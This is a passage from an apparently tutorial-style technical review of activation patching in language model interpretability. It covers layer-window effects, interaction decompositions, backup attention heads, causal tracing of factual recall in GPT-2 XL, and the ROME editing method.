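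Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler edit for the same model. They could easily extract the board once they labelled discs as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. To flip a disc, they added a fixed vector to the residual stream at every layer, which reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. When they varied which layers they edited, the model's predictions changed only if they edited enough of them. They suggest that the model may still use information from earlier layers, or that it may repair itself as in the Hydra effect, but they did not test which is right.

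These edits differ from a window patch in one important respect. In a window of residual patches at the last token, only the last patch counts. Li and colleagues changed only what the probe needed and left the rest of the state in place, so whatever a layer computed from the altered board could carry over to the next. Starting late therefore worked badly, because too few layers remained to turn the new board into new moves. Starting early also worked badly, since the first layers have not yet formed a reliable board. (The main text gives the fourth layer as the best starting point, an appendix the fifth.)

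So the model's representation of the board influences its moves, and an edit has to hold over several layers to change them. These results would occur if the representation were divided into parts across those layers, but also if each layer had a complete representation and kept updating it from the earlier moves.

### One feature formed by several layers

Layers might also encode a feature jointly, so that no single layer's output represents it clearly. This idea, called cross-layer superposition, extends ordinary superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *fmxcoders* describes several MLPs building a feature together by acting in parallel on the residual stream.

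In an invented example, the MLP of layer 5 writes (1, 2) and the MLP of layer 6 writes (1, −2). The first number represents the feature being studied, and the second represents an unrelated feature that interferes with it. A later component outputs the first number minus the absolute value of the second, or 0 if the result is negative. With either layer alone, the difference is 1 − 2 = −1, so the output is 0. With both layers, the sum is (2, 0) because the interference cancels, so the output is 2.

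Single-layer patches should give the same results here as for complementary layers, and a residual patch after layer 6 would again recover everything. Patching alone therefore can't distinguish a jointly encoded feature from parts that each mean something on their own. To tell them apart, researchers need a way to look for features in several layers at once.

Lindsey and colleagues introduced one in 2024, the crosscoder. It builds on the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large set of features and describes each activation vector with only a few of them. A crosscoder does this for several layers together. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, it has one encoder and one decoder for each layer, but only one shared list of feature strengths, z:

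z = f(U(1)h(1) + … + U(L)h(L) + b)

h(l) ≈ V(l)z + c(l)

The matrices U(l) and V(l) are the encoder and decoder for layer l, b and c(l) are constants, and f typically sets negative values to zero. If a feature has large entries in the decoders of many layers, the crosscoder uses it to describe all of those layers. In the version above, every layer contributes to z, whereas a causal crosscoder uses only layers up to the one it describes.

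*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that Lindsey and colleagues found many features with large decoder entries in most layers and directions that drifted from one layer to the next. They considered this consistent with either cross-layer superposition or a feature that forms early and is amplified by later layers. Patching should give different results in the two cases. If an early layer forms the feature, ablating that layer's output should remove most of it. If several layers form it together, how much one ablation removes depends on what the later components need.

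*fmxcoders* finds that crosscoder weights are spread fairly evenly over the layers, but that each feature functionally depends on only one or two layers on average. Large decoder entries in many layers are therefore not enough to show that a feature is spread out, since the crosscoder may detect it in only one. The paper proposes a training method that worsens reconstruction for features that rely on a single layer, which pushes them to use more. This may well recover features that ordinary crosscoders miss. But because the method favours spread-out features, finding them is weak evidence that the model itself spreads them over layers.

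*fmxcoders* uses the term "global feature" both for features that several layers build together and for features that persist over many layers. Restoring one layer's output may do nothing for a feature that several layers build, but if a feature merely persists, restoring the output of the layer that wrote it may be enough.

### What a null result can mean

All these arrangements can produce null results for single layers, but so can the absence of anything relevant. Suppose a researcher patches 200 places in a model. Ten of them hold parts of a spread-out representation, and all ten give null results. Of the other 190, 170 also give null results because they play no role in the task. Spread therefore accounts for only 10 of the 180 null results, or about 6%. Before the experiment, the chance that any given place held part of a spread-out representation was already 5%, so a null result is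 almost no evidence of spread.

The content may also sit in a single layer at a token position that the researcher didn't patch. Or it may sit only in the patched layer, with later layers compensating for its removal.

Sometimes the patch itself also doesn't work properly. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) added typos and similar errors to questions that language models had answered correctly. When a model then answered incorrectly, they restored the states from the undamaged question one layer at a time and counted how often the correct answer returned. They also restored all layers together to get a ceiling, and inserted random noise to get a floor.

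The ceiling should be close to 100%, and it was for Phi-3.5. It was 90% for Llama-3-8B, but only 67% for Qwen2.5-7B, 60% for Gemma-2-9B and at most 65% for Mistral. Labiosa and colleagues treat results as reliable only if the ceiling is at least 80%, which excludes three of their five main models. They don't identify a cause, but typos can change how a word splits into tokens, and the clean and corrupted states may then no longer line up. When restoring every layer fails on four questions in ten, as it does for Gemma-2-9B, a weak result for one layer is poor evidence that the content is spread out.

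How large a layer's effect is also depends on the floor, which is the share of correct answers that random noise brings back. In Qwen2.5-14B, restoring a layer in the last third of the model brought back 42.3% of the correct answers, half of the 85% ceiling. But random noise brought back 20.5%, so these layers were only about a third of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

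## Why is a window effect not the sum of the single-layer effects?

For the two complementary MLPs, the single-layer effects add up to 0 and the joint effect is 1. For the redundant ones, the single-layer effects add up to 2 and the joint effect is also 1. The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the single-layer effects, so it is +1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

The total interaction of a window is easy to measure by patching the whole window, patching each layer alone, and subtracting the sum of the single-layer effects from the window effect. Its source is harder to identify. In these two examples, a later component responds nonlinearly to what the layers add. But layers that feed into one another produce interactions even in a linear network, and measuring the output in probabilities can create an interaction between layers that don't otherwise interact.

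### An exact formula for the gap

Let v(T) be the output when the researcher restores the layers in a set T and no others. With nothing restored, v(∅) is the output of the corrupted run, so the effect of restoring layer 1 alone is v({1}) − v(∅). Subtracting both single effects from the joint effect of two layers leaves

I({1, 2}) = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

For the complementary layers this is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, and for the redundant layers it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

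In a larger window, every set of two or more layers has a term of its own. The term for a set T is what remains of its joint effect after subtracting the single effects and the terms of all smaller sets inside T. Written out, this is

I(T) = sum over all R in T of (−1)^(|T|−|R|) v(R)

where |T| is the number of layers in T, and R runs through all subsets of T, including T itself and the empty set. The sign changes with each layer left out. For a window W, the decomposition is then

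v(W) − v(∅) = sum of the single-layer effects + sum of I(T) over all sets T of two or more layers in W

This is an algebraic identity, so it holds exactly for any network and any measure of the output. Suppose a set R contains some but not all of the window's layers, and k of them are outside it. When all the terms are added, the signs on v(R) sum to (1 − 1)^k = 0. Every such v(R) therefore cancels, leaving only v(W) and v(∅). Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use the same expansion for ablating attention heads and credit it to a 1964 paper by Gian-Carlo Rota.

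A window of w layers has 2^w subsets, and each subset of two or more layers has an interaction term. This gives 2^w − w − 1 terms: 1 for two layers, 11 for four, and 1,013 for ten. Computing every term for a ten-layer window takes 1,024 runs for each prompt and window position. Computing only the sum of the terms takes 12 runs (the corrupted run, ten single-layer patches and the joint patch).

Even a researcher who could afford all 1,024 runs might not learn much from the separate terms. Take the earlier example of ten layers that each add 0.1 to a sum, where the output rises from 0 to 1 as the sum goes from 0.4 to 0.6. Restoring any single layer does nothing, and restoring all ten gives an R of 1. These are the interaction terms:

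| Layers in the set | Number of sets | Interaction of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 or 4 | 375 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 252 | +0.5 | +126 |
| 6 | 210 | −2 | −420 |
| 7 | 120 | +4.5 | +540 |
| 8 | 45 | −7 | −315 |
| 9 | 10 | +7 | +70 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,013 | | +1 |

A researcher who tested only pairs of layers would find no interaction, although the layers depend on each other completely. The larger sets have terms in the hundreds that cancel to 1, and a set of seven layers with an interaction of +4.5 isn't a mechanism. At least for windows of more than a few layers, it is usually safer to interpret the total than the individual terms.

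### Paths that the sum counts twice

It is tempting to treat an interaction as a sign that layers combine in some nonlinear way. But a purely linear network can have one too. Suppose an input x passes through two layers with outputs m1 and m2, and the network's output is y:

m1 = x

m2 = 0.5(x + m1)

y = x + m1 + m2

The clean input is x = 1, which gives m1 = 1, m2 = 1 and y = 3. The corrupted input is x = 0, which makes everything 0. Restoration then has these effects:

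- Restoring m1 alone gives y = 1.5, because m2 responds to the restored m1 and contributes 0.5.
- Restoring m2 alone gives y = 1.
- Restoring both gives y = 2, because m2 now stays at its clean value of 1 whatever m1 does.

The single effects add up to 2.5 and the joint effect is 2, so the interaction is −0.5. Following each path from x to y shows where the half unit goes:

| Path | Contribution to y | Included in the effect of m1 | Included in the effect of m2 | Included in the joint effect |
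|---|---|---|---|---|
| x → y | 1 | no | no | no |
| x → m1 → y | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| x → m2 → y | 0.5 | no | yes | yes |
| x → m1 → m2 → y | 0.5 | yes | yes | yes |

Adding the two single-layer effects counts the last path twice, while the joint effect counts it once. Restoring m1 sends its half unit forward through m2. Restoring m2 brings back the same half unit, because the network computed the clean m2 from the clean m1. *How to use and interpret activation patching* calls a version of this point crucial for understanding restoration: the restored value of a component was computed from clean versions of everything before it.

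In a longer linear window, a path that runs through five of the layers is counted five times in the sum of the single-layer effects but only once in the joint effect. So if neighbouring layers mostly pass on and strengthen each other's contributions, the sum will be larger than the joint effect, possibly by a lot.

Statisticians have the same problem in mediation analysis, which studies how a cause works through intermediate variables called mediators. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2014), in *Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, extended its methods to several mediators and asked when the effects through each one add up to the effect through all of them. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* explains that an effect that runs through two mediators in a row can be credited to either one, and that both choices have a sensible interpretation. In the example above, the choice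 corresponds to the order of the patches. Restoring m1 first adds 1.5, and restoring m2 after it adds another 0.5. In the opposite order, each adds 1. Both orders give the correct total of 2, but the amount credited to m1 differs.

### When the later layer pushes back

Counting a path twice makes the sum too large only if the later layer passes the earlier one's contribution on with the same sign. Suppose instead that the second layer partly cancels the first:

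m2 = x − 0.5 × m1

The clean values are now m1 = 1, m2 = 0.5 and y = 2.5. Restoring m1 alone raises y by only 0.5, because m2 falls by half the amount the patch adds. Restoring m2 alone also raises y by 0.5. Restoring both raises it by 1.5, because m2 is held at its clean value. The window effect is 1.5 times the sum of the single effects, even though the network is still linear.

Windows of MLPs in GPT-2 XL had larger effects than the sums of their layers, and Zhang and Nanda suggest two nonlinear explanations. The layers may hold back corrupted information, and they may also together perform some crucial step, such as a large boost to the right answer's logit, that none of them can perform alone. But the example shows that a window effect can exceed the sum without any nonlinearity, if the window holds a later layer at its clean value and that layer would otherwise have worked against the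 patch. A window effect larger than the sum therefore doesn't have to mean that the layers compute something together. The correction between neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues measured in several model families would also make window effects larger than the sum, although they did not find it in GPT-2.

Comparing a window to a sum makes little sense for residual states, because each state contains most of the one before it. In the earlier invented case, restoring layer 10, 11, 12 or 13 alone gave an R of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 or 0.75, respectively. These values sum to 3.30, but restoring the whole window gives 0.90. The interaction of −2.40 reflects only the overlap between the states. The sum is a meaningful comparison for component outputs, where each patch restores a different term.

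### Interactions that come from the measure

Suppose three layers each add 2 to the logit difference between the right answer and the only alternative, and this difference is −4 in the corrupted run. The layers do not respond to each other, and nothing later in the network responds to them.

| Layers restored | Logit difference | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 0.02 |
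| One | −2 | 0.12 |
| Two | 0 | 0.50 |
| Three | 2 | 0.88 |

In logits, each layer has an effect of 2 and the three-layer window has an effect of 6, so there is no interaction. In probabilities, restoring each layer alone gains about 0.10, but restoring all three gains 0.86, nearly three times the sum of 0.30. For these probabilities, the formula gives an interaction of +0.28 for each pair of layers and −0.28 for all three together, but these values don't correspond to anything in the network.

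The same layers can produce an interaction with the opposite sign. If the corrupted run starts from a logit difference of 0, each layer alone raises the probability by 0.38, which adds up to 1.14, but the window raises it by only 0.50 because a probability can't go above 1. So whether the layers look complementary or redundant depends on how confident the model was in the wrong answer before the patch. The normalised restoration R does not fix this, because it divides every effect by the same gap between the clean and corrupted runs.

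*How to use and interpret activation patching* notes that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The guide also reports, as a rule of thumb from experience, that most patching effects are roughly additive in logits. This isn't guaranteed. A transformer rescales the final residual state just before computing its logits, so even a direct contribution to the residual stream doesn't change the logits by a fixed amount. Still, if a window's effect differs from the sum of its single-layer effects in probabilities but not in logits, the difference gives no reason to think that the layers work together.

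### Interaction as curvature

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give a detailed mathematical treatment of interactions in activation patching. They begin with a single component, such as one MLP, and compare it with its bypass, meaning everything else that reaches the same point of the residual stream. Either of the two can be clean or corrupted, which makes four runs. Their interaction term combines the outputs:

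INT = clean − (corrupted with the component restored) − (clean with the component ablated) + corrupted

Rearranging this gives the effect of ablating the component as the effect of restoring it plus INT, so the two directions of patching give the same effect for a component only if its INT is zero.

They then show that INT depends on curvature, which is how much the output's slope changes as the residual stream moves between the four runs. Let δ(M) be the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, let δ(B) be the same difference for the bypass, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the output, averaged over the region between the four runs. Then

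INT = δ(M)ᵀ H δ(B)

This is easy to check when the vector is a single number and the output is its square. Suppose everything is 0 in the corrupted run, and in the clean run the component adds 1 and the bypass adds 2. The output is then 9 with both changes, 1 with only the component's, 4 with only the bypass's and 0 with neither, and 9 − 1 − 4 + 0 = 4. The second derivative of a square is 2, and multiplying it by the two changes also gives 2 × 1 × 2 = 4.

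So INT can't be larger than the size of δ(M) times the size of δ(B) times the strongest curvature in the region. It is zero if the component or its bypass is the same in both runs, or if their effects on the output add, as they do when the output is a linear function of the residual stream.

If neither of two layers in a window responds to the other, the same calculation gives their interaction as the average curvature between the runs, multiplied by the change in each layer's output. More strongly corrupted prompts change every layer's output more, so they can produce larger interactions.

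### Why low curvature does not prevent double counting

The condition for a zero INT might seem to guarantee that single-layer effects add up whenever a model is close to linear. It doesn't, as the first linear network above shows. Its INT is zero for both layers:

- For m1, the four outputs give 3 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 0 = 0.
- For m2, they give 3 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 0.

Yet the two layers have an interaction of −0.5. In the calculation for m1, m2 is part of the later network, which responds to m1 in the same way in all four runs. A joint patch instead fixes m2, which cuts the connection from m1 to m2. The condition doesn't cover this cut, because it concerns only how the intact network responds to changes.

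Turning both patches on gradually makes this visible. Let s go from 0 to 1 as the researcher moves m1 from its computed value to its clean one, and let t do the same for m2. Starting from the corrupted run, the output is

y = s + 0.5 × s × (1 − t) + t

The middle term is the part of m1's effect that passes through m2. It contains the product of s and t, which makes the two patches interact even though all the network's equations are linear. The second patch multiplies the first patch's path through m2 by a factor that goes to zero as t approaches 1.

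So low curvature ensures that restoration and ablation agree about one component. The effects of several layers add up if the model is linear and no layer in the window responds to another. Layers at the same token position in a transformer nearly always violate the second condition to some extent, because each layer's input is the running sum of the earlier layers' outputs.

*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) studies a related problem by changing a component's weights so that it can no longer write in a chosen direction, rather than replacing its activations. It compares the edited network with a prediction that treats all the removed contributions as independent, and splits the error into one part for each edited block and a remainder for interactions between layers. If the edits affect only MLPs, the parts within blocks are zero because no other step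 in a block depends on the MLP, which comes last. The remainder then contains all the interaction between MLPs.

For two layers, Khemais derives an exact expression for the remainder but proves no useful limit on its size. In the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a limit on how strongly a single attention head responds to a change was satisfied at all twelve places tested, but combining such limits across all the layers between two edits is still an open problem. The same model showed a measurable interaction in three of five examples of the names task, in which a model has to pick the person who receives an object. This is a small test in a preprint by a single author, but it shows that interactions can occur between components in layers that are not next to each other.

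### Ablation reverses some signs but not others

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the decomposition for ablation. Let Y(C) be the output of the clean run after the researcher has replaced all components in the set C with their corrupted values. Then

Y(∅) − Y(C) = sum of the single ablation effects + sum of xINT(T) over all sets T of two or more components in C

where xINT(T), the cross-interaction, is the same alternating sum as I(T) with its overall sign reversed, because ablation measures a loss. They also split each single ablation effect into the component's restoration effect and its INT. The full decomposition thus separates a component's interaction with the rest of the model from its interactions with the other patched components.

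Comparing their results with window studies requires some care, because a positive interaction can mean different things under restoration and ablation. For the earlier examples, the formulas give:

| Example | Interaction under restoration | Interaction under ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary layers | +1 | −1 |
| Redundant layers | −1 | +1 |
| Linear chain, m2 strengthens m1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
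| Linear chain, m2 works against m1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

If two layers do not respond to each other, the interaction is calculated from the same four outputs under restoration and ablation, but with opposite signs. In a linear chain, the interaction comes from a path through both layers, and patching the second layer cuts that path in either direction, so the sign stays the same. A window effect above the sum under restoration could mean that the layers complement each other or that the later one counteracts the earlier one. Ablating the same layers would give a negative interaction if only the first were true and a positive one if only the second were, but a real network may well contain both.

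### Attention heads that name the right person

Vaidyanathan and colleagues run their main experiments on GPT-2 small with the names task, in which one name occurs twice in the clean prompt. They use 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each corrupted prompt has the same structure as the clean one but three unrelated names, so no name occurs twice. An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel, and GPT-2 small has 144 heads in total. In 2022, Wang and colleagues identified 26 of these heads as the circuit for this task, meaning the set of components responsible for it.

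They replaced the outputs of whole groups of heads with corrupted ones, at all token positions, and measured how far the logit difference in favour of the right name fell:

| Heads ablated | Average fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads of the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 other heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating every head does less damage on average than ablating only the circuit. This was true of 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few extreme cases do not explain the average. The separate effects of ablating the circuit and ablating the other heads add up to 6.19, but the joint effect is smaller because the cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52. While the circuit is intact, the other heads help the model, and ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is ablated, they push the output towards the wrong name, and ablating them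 raises the logit difference by 1.08.

Widening the window does not necessarily increase the effect. R can fall if the added layers counteract the rest of the window under the conditions that the patch creates.

Restoring a single head can also have a very different effect from ablating it. Name mover heads copy the right name to the output. Restoring the strongest of them, head 9 of layer 9, raises the logit difference by 2.58, but ablating it lowers the difference by only 0.29. An induction head in layer 5, which helps to detect that a name occurs twice, shows the reverse pattern. Restoring it alone raises the logit difference by just 0.02, but ablating it lowers the difference by 1.08, so it ranks 19th of all heads by restoration and second by ablation. Its output is useful only if later heads can also use the rest of the clean input.

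The size of the interactions also depends on the corrupted prompts. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped names but kept a repeated name in the corrupted prompt, the interactions of single heads largely disappeared, and both directions ranked the heads in nearly the same order. But the induction head dropped out of the top 26 of the ablation ranking, because detecting a repeated name doesn't distinguish two prompts that both contain one. Choosing prompts to keep interactions small may therefore hide components that matter.

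### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues also described eight backup heads, which seemed to take over when they ablated the three name movers. Gong and colleagues report that ablating the three name movers together changes the logit difference by only 0.28, from its original value of 2.57. Ablating the three name movers and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the eleven separate effects.

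Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how each backup head's importance changes after the name movers are ablated. The clearest case is head 2 of layer 10 (L10H2). Ablating it lowers the logit difference by 0.05 in the intact model but by 0.31 after the name movers are ablated, so the cross-interaction is +0.26. Another backup head, L11H2, reduces the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model but increases it by 0.24 after the name movers are ablated.

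But three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers showed almost no change, with a cross-interaction of at most 0.02 in either direction. Each has a negative INT, which might have suggested that it duplicates the name movers. A head's interaction with the rest of the model therefore doesn't show which components it interacts with, and the researchers had to ablate specific groups to find out.

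Testing all groups of heads would take too many runs, so Gong and colleagues measure each candidate head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers. They prove that the change in effect equals the sum of all interaction terms that link the candidate to the removed heads. With three heads removed, one comparison gives the sum of seven terms. Similarly, adding a layer to a window adds its single-layer effect plus all its interactions with the layers already in the window.

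Heads whose effect grew most were usually the known backups. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, the method scored 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. The score fell to about 0.40 when Gong and colleagues instead removed sets of three other heads whose removal did similar damage, so the backups do not respond to just any disturbance of this size. Gong and colleagues removed heads by setting their outputs to zero, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues inserted outputs from corrupted prompts, which may partly explain why the two groups describe the backup heads differently.

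The opposite sign appears among heads that pass information from one to the next. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 use information about which name occurs twice, which they get from nine earlier heads. All 36 pairs between the two groups have a negative cross-interaction, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503. Ablating the earlier head of a pair removes some of the later head's input, so ablating the later head as well has less effect. The negative sign fits both complementary components and a linear chain in which the second component strengthens the first, and ablation alone can't distinguish between them.

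### Neighbouring MLP layers

All of these patches replaced attention heads, not layer windows. The decomposition still applies to windows because its proof doesn't depend on what the components are, and single effects can fail to add up for the same reasons. But the sizes and signs measured for heads do not carry over. Heads in the circuit for the names task have unusually distinct roles, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that when a function is spread over many components, interactions mix several relationships and become hard to interpret. Functions seem more likely to be spread out in this way across the layers in a window, since each layer contains many heads or thousands of neurons.

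A smaller experiment in the same work comes closer to ablating a window of layers. It uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 32. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the average logit of the valid endings minus the average logit of the others. They ablated the first four MLPs, one at a time and in pairs, by replacing each MLP's outputs with averages from prompts whose starting year ends in 01.

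Ablating MLP 1 alone lowered the measure by 0.374, and ablating MLP 2 alone lowered it by 0.517. The two effects add up to 0.891, but ablating both layers together lowered it by 1.107, about 24% more. The interactions of all three neighbouring pairs were:

| Neighbouring MLPs | Interaction under ablation |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.286 |
| 1 and 2 | +0.216 |
| 2 and 3 | +0.134 |

In the first four layers of one model on one task, the sum of the single-layer effects overstates the joint effect for one pair of neighbouring MLPs and understates it for the other two. Earlier work described these MLPs as a chain in which most depend on those before them, which would explain the overstatement. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the understatement to overlap, with MLP 2 partly compensating for the loss of either neighbour. If the overlap is simple redundancy, restoring MLPs 1 and 2 together in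 a corrupted run should recover less than the sum of their separate effects, even though ablating them together does more damage than the sum of ablating each alone.

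## What did windows show in studies of factual recall?

The best-known window experiments concern factual recall, in which a model completes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". Researchers ran most of them in 2022 and 2023 on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), which are old and small by today's standards. A 2026 study repeated the main measurements on Gemma-2-2B.

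### Tracing a thousand facts

For their causal tracing experiments, Meng and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. They added noise to the subject's tokens and repeated each test with ten samples of noise. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. They report a gap of 18.6 percentage points, which they call the total effect.

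They then restored clean states at one token position at a time and averaged the results over all the prompts. These are the strongest effects at the last token of the subject's name, together with the strongest effect of attention anywhere in the prompt:

| Restored states | Token | Gain in probability (points) | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One residual state, layer 15 | Last of subject | 8.7 | 0.47 |
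| Ten MLP outputs | Last of subject | 6.6 | 0.35 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last of subject | 1.6 | 0.09 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last of prompt | 8.0 | 0.43 |

The new finding was a strong effect in the middle layers at the end of the subject's name, many layers before the prediction. There was also a strong effect at the end of the prompt, which was expected because the model makes its prediction there.

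### One residual state against ten MLP outputs

The first row of the table comes from restoring a single vector, and the other rows come from restoring ten. Partly for this reason, the ratio of 6.6 to 8.7 doesn't show that MLPs supply about three quarters of what makes the residual state effective.

The residual state after layer 15 contains the contributions of layers 0 to 15. The best MLP window is centred on about layer 17, so it runs from about layer 13 to layer 22. Only three of its ten layers contribute to the layer-15 state, and the window leaves out the contributions of the MLPs in layers 0 to 12. The two patches therefore restore largely different things, and neither effect is part of the other.

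The figure of 8.7 is also uncertain. According to the appendix, restoring the best single state raises the probability of the right answer to 15.0% on average, only 6.5 points above the corrupted run. It also gives 15.0% for the best MLP window. If the appendix is right, restoring one residual state has about the same effect as restoring ten MLP outputs.

The comparison between MLPs and attention is much fairer, because both windows contain ten outputs at the same token. At the end of the subject's name, MLPs had about four times the effect of attention. But attention had a larger effect at the end of the prompt than MLPs had at the subject, so MLPs aren't necessarily more important overall.

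Averages over 1,000 prompts also hide how much the best place to patch varies between prompts. When Meng and colleagues picked the best MLP window separately for each prompt, the average probability reached 23.6%, or about 0.82 of the gap. Some of this increase is a selection effect, because the highest of many noisy values tends to be too high. But some prompts clearly don't follow the average pattern. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the last word, and for the location of Mitsubishi Electric it was "Mitsubishi".

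### A test without restored windows

A second experiment provides evidence for the role of MLPs without comparing the effect of restoring one state to that of restoring ten. Meng and colleagues again restored a single residual state at the end of the subject's name, but held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. The restored state could still influence the answer through attention and the residual stream, but not by changing the outputs of later MLPs at that token.

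When the MLPs were held at their corrupted values, restoring a state in the lowest layers had almost no effect, while restoring one in higher layers kept most of its effect. Early states therefore seem to need the MLPs that follow, and later states seem to already contain what those MLPs add. Holding attention at its corrupted values produced no similar change.

This is good evidence that MLPs between the early and later states matter, but it doesn't show which ones, because the experiment held all of them fixed at once.

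### The accumulation hypothesis

From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle MLP takes in a representation of the subject and adds memorised properties of that subject. These contributions add up over the middle layers, and attention in higher layers then copies the sum to the last token. They also proposed that no single middle layer has a special role, and conjectured that any of them could store any given fact.

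The negligible effects of single MLP outputs fit this hypothesis, but they also fit other explanations, such as later MLPs counteracting a restored one. The claim that the layers are interchangeable has less support. It draws on a 2021 study by Zhao and colleagues of BERT, an older language model. Meng and colleagues cite this study for the finding that changing the order of layers makes little difference, while *Does Localization Inform Editing?* cites it for the claim that arbitrary swaps greatly damage a model. Both could be true of different swaps, but then it matters which layers are swapped.

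### Windows against sums of single layers

If the contributions add up, restoring a window should have about the same effect as the sum of the single-layer effects. Zhang and Nanda tested this in 2023. They restored each MLP output in GPT-2 XL on its own at the end of the subject's name, then summed the effects of neighbouring layers. With a width of five, for example, the value for layer 4 is the sum of the effects of layers 2 to 6. They compared the highest such sum in the middle layers with the highest effect of restoring a window of the same width.

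They first used noise and probabilities, as in the original experiments:

| Window width | Window peak divided by peak of the sums | Peak of the sums as a share of the window peak |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 | 71% |
| 5 | 1.75 | 57% |
| 10 | 1.59 | 63% |

The windows had clearly larger effects than the sums. But the last column, which follows from the ratios, shows that the sums still reached more than half of the window peak at every width. Single layers with weak effects can account for much of a strong window effect just by being numerous. (The two peaks may be at different layers, so the remainder is only a rough estimate of the interaction within any one window.)

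If the ratio of 1.59 also held for the MLP window that gained 6.6 points, the ten single effects would add up to about 4.2 points, or 0.4 points each on average. That is about 2% of the total effect, small enough to look negligible on a graph. In the invented example that introduced windows, five layers also had an R of 0.02 each, but their joint effect was five times the sum of their single effects, while the measured ratio for five layers is only 1.75.

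The ratio was lower for ten layers than for five, so the interaction doesn't keep growing relative to the sum as windows get wider. Wider windows still made the effect look more concentrated, with a higher peak in the middle layers, while the single-layer results had only a fairly weak peak at layer 15.

Across the other combinations of width, measure and corruption, the window peak was typically at least 20% higher than the peak of the sums. These combinations include logit differences, so the excess is probably not due only to probabilities exaggerating joint effects. The experiment measures the size of the excess but doesn't distinguish between the two causes Zhang and Nanda propose, suppressed corruption and joint computation.

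Patching single layers first, as they advise, also lets a researcher see how much the joint patch adds, which a graph of window effects alone doesn't show. The researcher can sum the single-layer effects over a window of any width without further runs, then compare that sum with the effect of patching the whole window at once.

### Peaks that depend on the corruption

How researchers corrupt the prompt can change the height of the peak more than the choice between windows and sums does. Zhang and Nanda found a clear peak around layer 16 when they corrupted the prompt with noise and patched windows of five MLPs. When they instead swapped the subject for another, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, the peak hardly stood out. Across window widths, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects. It was much weaker after the swap whether they measured probabilities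 or logit differences.

Results from the names task in GPT-2 small give some support to their suspicion that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms. Restoring the outputs of a few important attention heads brought back the whole logit difference after a swap (R = 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (R = 0.49). This is a reason to distrust noise, but it doesn't explain the higher peak in factual recall, because noise made restoration less effective in the names task.

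The similarity between the two subjects may be part of the explanation. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous European landmarks, so the corrupted run still contains much of the right information, and restoring the MLP outputs only needs to change what differs between them. Noise can remove even the information that the subject is a landmark, so restoring the MLP outputs has to recover more. Neither study tested this explanation.

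Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the results with noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks with GPT-J, swapping produced the more concentrated effects.

The choice of measure also affects which token seems to matter most. With windows of five MLPs, they added up the effects over all layers at the last token of the subject's name and divided the total by the effects at its middle tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio in probabilities | Ratio in logit differences |
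|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token of the subject has by far the largest effect under both kinds of corruption when effects are measured in probabilities. When they are measured in logit differences, it is only slightly ahead after a swap and falls behind the middle tokens after noise. The accumulation hypothesis places recall specifically at the last subject token, so part of its support depends on measuring in probabilities.

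### How to store a new fact in one layer

A window peak suggests where a model recalls a fact, so that seems a natural place to change it. Meng and colleagues tested their hypothesis partly by editing facts there. They developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which rewrites one fact by changing the weights of a single MLP.

ROME treats the second weight matrix of the MLP, W, as a store that turns a key into a value. The key is a pattern of activity that represents the subject, and the value is what the MLP adds to the residual stream. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, for example, the method goes through three steps:

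1. It finds the key k for "Space Needle" by averaging the MLP's internal activations over several texts that end with the name.
2. It searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP outputs v at the end of the name. The search also penalises changes to the model's general description of the subject.
3. It changes W so that the key now produces the new value, with as little disturbance as possible to other stored associations.

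The new matrix is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ chosen so that W′k = v

where C describes which keys normally occur in text. Because the added term is the product of one column and one row, it is a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name.

On 10,000 test questions, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 99.8% of the time after ROME edited one of its MLPs, up from 22.2%. Yet restoring the normal output of any one MLP had a negligible effect. These results are compatible because patching can only restore what a layer normally contributes, whereas ROME searches for an output that produces the new answer.

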